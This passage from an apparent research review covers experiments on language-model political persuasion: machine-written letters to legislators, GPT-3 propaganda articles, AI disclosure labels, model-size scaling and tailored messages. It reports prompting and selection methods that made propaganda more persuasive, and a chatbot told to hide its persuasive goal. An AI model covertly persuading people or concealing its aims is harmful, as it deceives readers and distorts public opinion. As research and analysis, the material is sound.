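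Replies are even weaker evidence of persuasion. In a letter on reproductive rights described by Gothamist, GPT-3 wrote as Margaret, a 15-year-old girl with "a good friend who became pregnant and had an abortion". The legislator who replied greeted Margaret personally and thanked her for urging support for wider access to reproductive health care. A legislator who already supported wider access would write the same thing. The researchers did not measure legislators' opinions before and after the letters.

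Counting automatic acknowledgments as replies also makes the relative gap look smaller, because they raise both reply rates equally. A contributor to PoliticsHome was confident in 2026 that nearly every letter to a British MP now gets at least a holding reply, which acknowledges the letter without answering it. If, as an illustration, 10 percent of the letters in each of the Cornell groups had got only an automatic message, people would have answered 7.3 percent of the students' letters and 5.4 percent of GPT-3's. The gap would still be 1.9 points, but GPT-3's letters would have got 26 percent fewer real answers, instead of 11 percent.

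A letter can influence a legislator even if it gets no reply. In The New Republic, the former congressman recalls that his briefing memos usually included a count of constituents' emails and phone calls about an upcoming vote, and an office can count a letter without answering it. Kreps and Kriner were most worried about false counts. Legislators have long taken a letter as a sign that an issue matters to the writer, because writing one took effort. With a language model, it takes almost none. The experiment showed that offices would spend time on machine-written letters, but not whether the letters changed anyone's estimate of public opinion. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask legislators what their voters think and compare the answers of those who had received the letters with those of a control group.

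### The ethics of deceiving officials

Kreps and Kriner could hardly have told the legislators about the test, because legislators who knew that some of their mail was fake would have read it differently. Gothamist reports that Cornell gave the design an extra ethics review because it involved deception.

Daniel Linville, who chairs the Technology and Infrastructure Committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, objected to the experiment after he learned about it. According to The Intermountain's column *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), he said that state legislators often share a small staff and that many answer their mail alone while holding another job. He also said the professors had not answered his questions about faking constituents. The column wrongly describes all the letters as machine-written. It calls the legislators "victims" and argues for a law to discourage activist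 groups from sending AI-written letters under false names.

Legislators sent about 5,300 replies. If each took ten minutes (an assumed figure), they spent about 880 hours answering people who did not exist. The average was about seven minutes per legislator, but those who answered every letter spent far more. The letters could also have misled legislators about opinion in their districts. Kreps and Kriner reduced this risk by choosing each letter's political side at random, so left-wing and right-wing letters roughly balanced across the country. But each legislator received only four or five letters. For a legislator who received five, the chance that at least four came from the same side was 37.5 percent.

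Researchers in Britain had similar trouble. In November and December 2020, Campbell and Bolet's team sent every MP two short emails asking how they and their party would respond to the economic impact of the pandemic. The reaction led Campbell and Bolet to write about the issues it raised in *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness: How to Do It and Stay Out of Trouble* (2021).

A test of language models could use real constituents instead of invented ones. Half of the volunteers could write to their own legislator unaided, and the other half could send a model's letter arguing for a position they hold. The legislators still wouldn't know about the experiment, but they would learn what some of their voters really think. The letters could also include real names and towns, so the results would apply better to ordinary mail. But researchers would have to recruit volunteers in thousands of districts.

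### Later models and more suspicious readers

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a later model. The 1.9-point gap is for GPT-3 in 2020 and may not hold for the models of 2026, because both the models' writing and the readers have changed.

The closest later evidence from outside a laboratory concerns petitions. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines what happened after a petition website gave its users an AI writing tool. Paid raters judged 203 petitions from before the change and 214 from after it, and on average they rated the later ones higher for writing quality and persuasiveness. As the title indicates, the petitions' outcomes did not improve. This is another reason not to treat a reader's opinion of the writing as a measure of its effect. But the result can't be used to predict legislators' reply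 rates, because a petition needs signatures from many strangers and a letter needs a reply from only one office.

The study also illustrates the problem with detection software. Its detector labeled 53.3 percent of petitions written after the website added its AI tool as AI-written, but also 9.4 percent of those written before. Some of those earlier petitions may be false alarms, and others may have been written with a different AI tool.

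Legislators now know that their mail may come from a language model. In *Arguing with the machine*, an elected representative complains of 2,500-word rebuttals that a model can produce in thirty seconds but that take hours to answer. The representative lists evenly balanced paragraphs, smooth transitions, long lists of numbered demands, and a style that doesn't match the supposed author's background as signs of machine writing. The complaint about style is similar to that of the legislators in 2020, who noticed formal language and a lack of local detail. The representative only knows about the letters that looked suspicious, so the number of machine-written letters that went undetected is unknown.

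This representative still promises to answer serious questions, but asks constituents to write in their own words. If the experiment were repeated, the gap in reply rates might therefore be larger than in 2020, even if the model's letters were much better, because offices might reject anything that looks polished. The students' letters might also get fewer replies if offices have started to distrust email in general. Kreps and Kriner expected something similar, and suggested that legislators would have to rely more on polls and town meetings.

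People who write to their legislators may change their behavior as well. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned survey experiment on this that builds on Kreps and Kriner's work. The researchers will give American adults different information about how language models can write political mail and then ask whether they think contacting their representatives is still effective.

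## 2021 to 2022: the first measurements of changed minds

Replies from legislators' offices could not show whether anyone had changed their mind, and CSET's survey on China and Afghanistan tested only messages its researchers had picked. Between December 2021 and December 2022, two research teams measured the opinions of about 13,000 Americans and compared people who had read a model's text with people who had not. Goldstein and colleagues tested propaganda articles about foreign policy, while Bai and colleagues tested short arguments for policies such as an assault weapons ban.

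### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Goldstein and colleagues started with six articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert and probably state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. They summarized the main point of each in one sentence. These included claims that Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border, that Western sanctions led to a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, and that most US drone strikes in the Middle East targeted civilians. Several of the six claims are false or debatable.

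The researchers used few-shot prompting to get GPT-3's versions. Each prompt contained one or two sentences from the original article that made its main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects for GPT-3 to imitate in style and structure. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded drafts that were much shorter or longer than the originals but otherwise used whatever the model produced, so their main result, unlike CSET's, does not depend on a person choosing good text.

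In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person first rated their agreement with four of the six claims, chosen at random, without reading anything about them. These ratings served as the control. Each person then read an article on each of the other two topics, either an original or a GPT-3 version, and rated their agreement with those two claims.

Without an article, people agreed or strongly agreed with a claim 24.4 percent of the time. The figure was 47.4 percent after an original propaganda article and 43.5 percent after one by GPT-3. GPT-3 raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83 percent of the 23-point increase from the original propaganda. The effect varied little with party, news habits or time spent on social media.

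On most topics, each of GPT-3's three articles persuaded about as many readers as the original. GPT-3 persuaded fewer readers overall because of a few weak articles, including two of its three on the border wall.

The real propaganda set a low standard. Only 38.7 percent of its readers found it trustworthy, and only 52.4 percent thought it well written. The design may also have favored GPT-3, because its prompt contained the claim the survey asked about, while the propaganda's writers may have cared more about some other point. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and, as a check, asked readers whether each article was trustworthy, reported facts, was well written and came from a native English speaker. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on all four questions. That makes it less likely that GPT-3's articles were worse overall and did well only because they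 argued for the claim in the survey, but it doesn't show whether the originals were better at making their other points.

After the survey, the researchers told participants that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information. This was the right thing to do, but it meant the researchers could not later measure how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

### Better prompts and human selection

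A propagandist would probably not publish everything GPT-3 wrote, so Goldstein and colleagues also estimated how much a fluent English speaker could increase the articles' persuasiveness by improving the prompt, choosing among the articles, or both.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without the two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
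| GPT-3 with an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 with an edited prompt, best article on each topic | 52.7% |

The original propaganda contained typing errors and bad grammar, so GPT-3 had been imitating flawed examples. The researchers edited the prompt by correcting the examples and replacing the excerpt from the original with their own plain statement of the claim. Agreement rose by 2.9 percentage points, and the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

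The simplest form of selection was to have someone read the 18 articles from the first prompt and drop any that did not make the intended claim in the title or text. Dropping the two that failed this check raised average agreement by 2.1 points. That implies agreement among readers of those two was roughly 19 points lower than among readers of the other articles on the same topics, so the two probably persuaded hardly anyone. GPT-3's shortfall against the real propaganda came largely from articles that strayed off topic, a fault CSET had also noticed.

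The figure of 52.7 percent needs more caution because the "best" article on each topic is the one that produced the most agreement in the survey itself. A propagandist could identify that article only by first testing them all on a sample of readers. Some of the gain is also luck. The survey used six originals and 18 articles from each of the two prompts, or 42 in total. If the researchers spread their readers evenly over them (an assumption), each article had about 390 readers. Even if three articles on a topic were equally persuasive, the highest-scoring one would then come out about 2 points above their average by chance, which is a third of the 6.3 points that picking the best article seemed to add. The originals had no such advantage, since there was only one per topic.

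### Arguments for a smoking ban and gun control

Bai and colleagues used domestic policies, on which many Americans already had opinions. In November and December 2022 they ran three experiments with 4,829 people in total. The first, with 1,203 participants, was about a ban on smoking in public places. The second, with 2,016 participants split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, was about an assault weapons ban.

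The prompt on smoking told GPT-3 to "try your best" to write about 200 words that could persuade a reader to agree with the sentence "We should enforce a total smoking ban in public places." The prompt didn't describe the reader or suggest a strategy. The assault weapons prompt, for GPT-3.5, followed the same pattern.

Human writers received the same prompts. They had good reason to make an effort, because the researchers offered the $100 bonus and told them that a future participant would read their message. They had to write at least 125 words on smoking or 200 on guns, and to rate their own support for the policy at 60 or higher out of 100. These writers were ordinary people recruited online, and comparisons with professional writers came later.

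Each reader's support was the average of five answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the attitude shifts in points.

| Policy | Model | Human writers | Model, with human selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The model did slightly better than the human writers on smoking and slightly worse on guns, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points in favor of the human writers to 2.1 points in favor of the model on smoking, and from 1.7 points in favor of the human writers to 0.7 in favor of the model on guns. These ranges are wide, given that the messages shifted opinions by only 2 to 4 points. The experiments rule out a large gap between GPT-3 and an ordinary person with $100 at stake, but one could still be noticeably better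 than the other.

In the third experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote 15 messages in support of each of four policies: a federal carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. Each of the 1,610 participants answered questions about one policy. Across the four policies, the messages raised support by 3.15 points, with a confidence interval from 2.3 to 4.0. This suggests that the model could persuade people on policies beyond those in the earlier experiments, but there were no human messages to compare it with.

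### Whether people can pick the best message

Bai and colleagues tested human selection more realistically than Goldstein and colleagues had. For each of the two policies, 300 supporters read five of the model's messages, drawn at random, and chose the one they thought would persuade best. Like campaign workers, they had to guess without seeing any results.

The chosen messages did better than unselected ones by about 1.5 points on smoking and 0.5 on guns. The pooled gain was 0.94 points, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Noels and colleagues take this to suggest that human selection doesn't necessarily help. That is fair, but the best estimate is still an improvement of about a third on an average shift of roughly 2.5 points, and the experiments were too small to distinguish that from no effect.

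The two studies suggest that selecting among drafts helps most when some of them are failures. Anyone can spot an article about Syria that never makes the intended claim, but choosing among five competent arguments for a smoking ban is much harder. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that even political practitioners predict poorly which messages will persuade. As models produced fewer failures, a human editor probably had less to add.

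### Larger effects on Democrats

In an exploratory analysis of the smoking and gun experiments, Bai and colleagues placed participants on a scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican and estimated that the model's messages moved strong Democrats 5.2 points more than strong Republicans. For human messages the difference was 3.9 points. The average shift was about 2.5 points, so if the average participant was near the middle of the party scale, strong Democrats moved by roughly 5 points and strong Republicans hardly at all.

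Every message in the three experiments argued for a policy, and Democrats favor most of the six policies more than Republicans do, so the results don't show that Democrats are easier for a machine to persuade. GPT-3.5 might have moved Republicans more with an argument against an assault weapons ban. Goldstein and colleagues found no substantial difference by party, perhaps because most of their claims, such as the one about medical supplies in Syria, were not associated with either party.

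Prior support also mattered when people read the model's text. Someone who began at 80 on the scale moved about 3 points more than someone who began at 20. The human messages showed no such pattern. Party and prior support overlap on these issues, so the experiments can't establish which made the difference.

The one-sided design also limits the findings to how well GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 argued for mostly liberal policies.

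### Why the propaganda effect looks ten times as large

GPT-3's propaganda raised the share of people who agreed by 19.1 percentage points, and its successor's gun-control messages raised average support by 1.81 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Because these are different measures, they don't show that propaganda works about ten times as well as an honest argument.

Goldstein and colleagues offered five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which would be spaced 25 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. If 19.1 percent of readers moved one step, from the neutral answer to "agree", and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 0.191 × 25 = 4.8 points. If the same readers moved two steps, from "disagree" to "agree", it would rise by 9.6 points. On the same scale, the propaganda effect might therefore be three to five times the gun-control effect.

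Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how familiar readers already were with each issue. Few Americans had considered whether Saudi Arabia was paying for a border wall, but most had heard the arguments about assault weapons many times. Whether Saudi Arabia was paying is also a question of fact, so a reader who believes the article has no reason left to disagree with its claim. A reader can accept every fact in a gun-control message, however, and still oppose the ban because they value the right to own the weapon.

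A later experiment supports this explanation. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, chose policies that people seldom discuss and that don't divide the parties, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, because weak opinions are easier to change. After people read one model-written message, their support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. This was more than five times the shift on assault weapons, and the messages used honest arguments rather than propaganda. The comparison is inexact because the experiment took place in 2024 and measured the change from before to after without a control group, so the figure may include some movement that the message did not cause.

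### How the model's writing differed from ordinary people's

Bai and colleagues also compared the text of 100 messages by the model and 100 by the human writers. They used software that counts words in categories such as pronouns and negations and combines some of the counts into scores from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Model | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Words of more than seven letters | 25.6% | 21.5% |
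| Reading level (US school grade) | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Score for analytic language | 82.8 | 58.9 |
| Score for authentic language | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| "I" and similar words | 0.01% | 0.66% |
| "We" and similar words | 2.57% | 1.47% |
| Negations such as "not" | 0.78% | 1.93% |

Words like "I" and "my" made up 0.01 percent of the model's text. Its messages averaged 237 words, so such a word appeared about once in every 42 messages, compared with one or two in a typical human message. The human writers drew on their own experience, while the model appealed to what "we" as a society should do. Readers noticed this difference and rated the model's messages 9.4 points lower on storytelling.

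GPT-3 could also write in a personal style. Its letters to state legislators told personal stories because the examples it was given were letters in the voice of constituents. Bai and colleagues asked for a persuasive message without saying who was speaking, and the model produced something like a short essay. A different prompt would probably have produced more stories.

The model's messages scored low for authentic language in the software analysis, but readers rated them about as authentic as the human ones, and about as warm, moral and creative. Despite the differences in style, 94.4 percent of those who read the model's messages in the gun experiment did not suspect that an AI program had written them.

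The model's messages seemed to persuade people by being logical, factual and calm, and the human ones by being original and distinctive. If so, different strengths happened to produce similar shifts in opinion. The evidence is only correlational. Readers who found a message logical also tended to change their views more, but they may have called it logical because they already liked the argument. An experiment would have to vary the logic and the storytelling separately to show which of them changes minds.

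Bai and colleagues repeated the smoking prompt with GPT-4 in November 2023 and found that its messages were linguistically very similar to GPT-3's. They inferred that newer models would probably have similar effects. Similar wording is weak evidence, since two messages can have the same share of long words but make quite different arguments.

### Judges who knew who had written the argument

Readers in both studies did not know that a machine had written the text. Palmer and Spirling (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Argue in Convincing Ways About Politics*, tested what happens when people do know. They collected arguments for and against positions in US politics from crowdsourced workers and a language model. The issues included abortion and gun rights, according to the summary by Goyal, Siddique and colleagues (2023) in *ChatGPT and Bard Responses to Polarizing Questions*.

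The model was probably OPT, which Meta released in 2022 as an open alternative to GPT-3. Palmer and Spirling cite OPT and Meta's later Llama, and refer readers to Spirling's case for open models over proprietary ones. They had the model write 300 arguments for four of their prompts to learn how many would be usable. They also curated both the model's arguments and the workers' before anyone judged them, so their results describe the model's usable arguments rather than its average output.

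Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then compared human and machine arguments and decided which was stronger. When they did not know who had written each argument, the model's arguments did at least as well as the human ones. A second group, told the true author of each argument, preferred the human ones, though Noels and colleagues describe the change as a slight drop in preference for the model's arguments. They also report that the model's arguments were generally easier to read and more positive in tone.

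A contest between two arguments measures something different from an attitude shift. Researchers often analyze such contests with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every argument a strength and estimates the chance that argument A beats argument B as

chance that A wins = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

An argument with a strength of 3 beats one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Doubling both strengths leaves that rate the same, so the rate doesn't measure how far either argument would move a reader. Two arguments about abortion could split their contests evenly because both are excellent or both are useless.

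Side-by-side comparison also exaggerates the effect of a mild dislike of machines. When two arguments are nearly equal, a judge who slightly prefers human authors can choose the human's argument for that reason alone. The same preference might not make the machine's argument any less convincing to that judge when read by itself.

Palmer and Spirling suggest that voters may see such models as dangerous, and they warn politicians about the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when fakes are common because they can dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake. If voters think less of machine-written arguments, as the preference they found suggests, a politician might also hurt an opponent just by alleging that a model wrote the opponent's speech.

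### Labels and their effect on opinions

Many governments want AI-written text to carry a label, partly in the hope that readers will treat it more critically. Experiments that measured opinions directly have mostly found that a label changes what people think of the text but not how much it persuades them, although Palmer and Spirling's result seems to support the governments' hope.

Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a model-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, after correcting its factual errors by hand. About a third saw a note saying that an "expert AI model" had written the message, another third saw a note saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no note. Everyone who read about a given policy saw the same text, and 92 percent of those who saw a note believed the note.

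Support rose by 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, a difference well within chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0 points). It rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant either. People who saw the AI label judged the message just as accurate and were just as willing to share it. Of those who saw no label, 39 percent thought a human had written the text and 31 percent thought an AI had, whereas in December 2022 nearly everyone assumed a human author.

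A small penalty from the AI label is still possible. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who had not believed their label, the AI label scored 1.8 points lower than the human one, a difference just short of significance. Older participants also responded worse to the AI label than to the human one. The word "expert" in the AI label may have made the machine sound more reliable than an ordinary warning would.

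Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a plainer label and a better sample. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 British adults, randomly selected from postal addresses, an article on universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's accuracy ratings by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy. It had no significant effect on support for a basic income, whether the article gave one side or both.

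This design is a weak test of persuasion for two reasons. Readers saw the label only at the end, after they had taken in the argument. Everyone also read an article, so the researchers could not tell whether the articles had changed support at all, and therefore whether there was any effect for a label to reduce.

Noels and colleagues list several studies in which labels did seem to matter. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people liked GPT-3's vaccination messages less when they knew the source. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that the label lowers trust even in headlines that are true or that a human wrote. All three studies measured opinions about the text, not changes in the reader's own view. An experiment on legal advice is harder to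 dismiss. People were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source, but not when they knew it. Still, following legal advice depends on trusting the adviser, and readers don't need to trust the source of an argument about college athletes to weigh it.

The best evidence that an AI label has almost no effect on persuasion comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In late July 2026, days before the European Union began to require that chatbots identify themselves as AI, 1,500 British adults chatted with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent label before and throughout the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to test whether the label's effect was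 smaller than 3.7 points in either direction, and it was. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which can happen because the sample is too small.

The label gave people almost no new information, because 98 or 99 percent of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Of those who had seen no label, 29.5 percent remembered seeing one.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. People argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind it. Everyone in the group learned about both the chatbot's purpose and its concealment, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also relied on an honest disclosure, which a covert campaign like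 those Goldstein and colleagues studied would have no reason to make. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures would have to be binding and open to audit.

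## 2023 to 2025: larger models and single messages

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuaded readers about as well as ordinary people did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people expected better models to be more persuasive. Over the next two years, researchers compared GPT-4 with professional consultants, tested models of very different sizes, and had GPT-4 adapt its messages to each reader. The models they used are long out of date, but their experiments are still the main evidence on whether better models write more persuasive single messages, meaning fixed texts that the reader cannot reply to.

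### GPT-4 against political consultants

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with professionals instead of the ordinary writers used in earlier studies. The researchers asked eight consultants from American political consulting firms for messages of less than 200 words on vaccine mandates, deportations, and whether US elections are rigged. The consultants wrote 18 messages, three for each side of each issue. GPT-4 got nearly the same request, with a target of 187 words, the average length of the consultants' messages.

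In late 2023, 4,955 Americans took part, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Most read one message on each issue and then rated their support, while a control group rated theirs without reading anything. Some read a plain GPT-4 message. Others read one that GPT-4 wrote after the researchers told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, without naming the party. The table shows how many more points GPT-4 moved readers than the consultants did.

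| Position argued | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 in the voice of the reader's party |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response to pandemics | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 | −1.1 |

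GPT-4 had a clear lead only on the three right-leaning positions, and all eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so they don't seem to have made less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. On the three left-leaning positions, plain GPT-4 led by an average of 0.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4 therefore roughly matched professionals arguing for their own side. A conservative campaign would hire conservative consultants, so GPT-4's larger leads on the right-leaning positions are poor evidence that such a campaign would gain by using it instead.

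Three messages per position is also a small sample. In the study of model size described below, the effects of messages by the same model on the same issue had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If that was true here, two equally good writers with three messages each would often differ by 2 or 3 points by chance. The consultants were also working in an unusual way. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that professionals often develop material in groups over weeks or months, and may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. In 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported a clearer advantage for newer models, though in conversations rather than single messages.

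Writing in the voice of the reader's own party added little to GPT-4's persuasiveness. Compared with plain GPT-4 messages, messages in that voice did about 1.2 points better when arguing for the three statements and 1.3 points worse when arguing against them, and neither difference was significant. The other party's voice did seem to make messages less persuasive. In arguments against vaccine mandates, the matching voice beat the mismatched one by 3.7 points but was no better than the plain message, which implies that the mismatched voice reduced persuasion by about 4 points. GPT-4's partisan voices may not have been convincing, since readers identified the party being imitated only 46 percent of the time.

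Readers were more likely to suspect AI than in the experiment of December 2022, but no better at telling its messages from the consultants'. About 22 percent of the people who read GPT-4's messages thought an AI had written them, up from about 5 percent in the earlier experiment. Among those who read only the consultants' messages, 25 percent thought an AI had written what they read.

### Persuasion and model size

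GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in its training data and post-training as well as its size, so comparing the two can't show what size contributes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of size in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They fine-tuned 22 open models from five families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. They also included two of the strongest commercial models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

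Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans each read one of these messages, a human-written message that had worked well in earlier research, or nothing, and then rated their support for a policy. The issues included work requirements for Medicaid, assisted suicide, border restrictions and abolishing the Electoral College. Guns, abortion and policing were again missing. The closest topics to policing were voting rights for people convicted of felonies and solitary confinement for juveniles.

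A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models moved them further, but with diminishing returns. The researchers' main estimate was

extra attitude shift = 1.26 × ln(larger size / smaller size)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a model ten times as large, such as one with 70 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, this gives 1.26 × 2.30 = 2.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 4.3. That increase takes 63 billion extra parameters. Adding another 63 billion, to reach 133 billion, would gain only 0.8 points. Another 2.9 points would require a model of 700 billion.

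None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, and neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The second result is weak evidence that the models were equally persuasive, because each of the smallest models had only about 350 readers, too few to detect a modest difference. If the commercial models had 300 billion parameters, as the researchers assumed, the formula predicts that they would be 4.7 points more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter model. The overall trend is better evidence than a comparison of any two models because it uses data from all 24.

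The 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, predicted "an imminent ceiling" on what larger models could gain, although its logarithmic curve has no ceiling, since every tenfold increase in size adds the same 2.9 points. The published version dropped the word "law" from its title and tested other curves. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which levels off. It implies that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be less than 1 point more persuasive and one with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more persuasive.

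The curves fit the data almost equally well, however. The researchers left out each model in turn and used the others to predict its readers' average attitude. The prediction error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for a power law. The power law would allow future models to gain as much as 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and they did not know the sizes of the two commercial models. If those had about 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggested, the case for a curve that levels off is stronger. The ceiling is therefore a reasonable extrapolation, but nobody had observed it.

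### Why larger models did better

To find out why larger models were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on the topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4's scores matched theirs 96 percent of the time, so the team used it to score the full set.

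The researchers estimated that models averaging 2 or less out of 3 on the three-part score persuaded nobody. Persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Message length, reading level, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not significantly predict how persuasive a model was. Once the researchers adjusted for the score, the link between model size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

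To see how this would produce a ceiling, suppose that any competent message moves readers 8 points and any failed one moves them 0. A small model that succeeds 60 percent of the time would average 4.8 points, a larger one that succeeds 95 percent of the time would average 7.6, and a perfect one would average 8. Making the perfect model larger wouldn't help, because it would have no failures left to remove. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already scored 3 out of 3. The explanation also fits the 2021 results for GPT-3's propaganda, where two articles that missed their point accounted for much of the shortfall.

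But the score can only identify bad messages. A dull argument and a brilliant one both get 3 out of 3, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can't improve further. The analysis is also correlational. Larger models may have improved in other, unmeasured ways as they became more coherent, such as by choosing better evidence. The preprint said that coherence and staying on topic appeared to account for the larger models' advantage, while the published version treats them only as a possible explanation.

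The ceiling also applies only to models not trained to persuade. The researchers put it at roughly 12 points across the issues they tested and noted that it could be higher with such training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) later tested this and found that post-training for persuasion could increase persuasiveness more than model size did, and that conversations persuaded more than single messages.

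For a campaign, the more practical result may be that a small model was good enough. In a pilot with 2,325 people, a 7-billion-parameter model with the cheap fine-tuning persuaded about as well as Meta's own version of the model, which had much more extensive post-training. In 2021, the cost of running GPT-3 was still an obstacle to mass-producing political messages. By 2024, anyone who could run a small open model could write messages about as persuasive as those from the best commercial models.

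Results also varied widely by issue. According to the preprint, the messages had a fairly small effect on views of affirmative action, where larger models had little advantage, and a much greater effect on views of privatizing veterans' health care, where size helped more. This may be because people were less familiar with veterans' health care.

### Messages fitted to the reader

Even if a better argument was hard to find, a campaign might still choose the right argument for each person. Tailoring used to require staff to write many versions of a message, but a language model can write one for every voter. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments. If the same argument works best on everyone, a tailored message can at best match a generic one, and a wrong guess about the reader makes it less persuasive.

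In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this on 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. A web application put between one and nine of these facts into GPT-4's prompt and immediately showed the participant the resulting message. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use the facts to choose its arguments and tone but not to mention them. Other participants read a generic message, a message tailored to the wrong facts, or nothing. The table gives attitude shifts in points, compared with the control group.

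| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Overall, the generic message did 1.4 points better than the correctly tailored one, which could be due to chance. On China and NATO, the generic message was significantly better. Tailoring did best on digital privacy, but messages tailored to the wrong person did equally well there, so accurate information about the reader can't explain the result. Almost everyone already supported renewable energy, which left little room for any message to increase support.

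Giving GPT-4 more information didn't help either. Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, and messages based on nine facts did no better than those based on one. No single fact, such as party or age, was more useful than the others. Tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people.

GPT-4 may have tailored its messages too weakly or too crudely. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think the message would appeal most to someone somewhat like themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or stereotyped them. Alternatively, the best case for sanctions may not depend on the reader's age or religion. Coppock and colleagues' tests of campaign advertisements, in which party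 and state made little difference, support this explanation.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared tailored messages with conversations. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another with 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial political topics. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, using a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions and let people find their own reasons to change.

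Most versions moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and willingness to vote for a candidate with the opposing position shifted by a similar amount. The generic, tailored and argumentative versions had similar effects. The interview was often the weakest, with no significant effect on views about immigration, although the researchers had expected it to do best and the generic message to do worst. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a 1-point gain from tailoring, which would increase a 3-point effect by a third.

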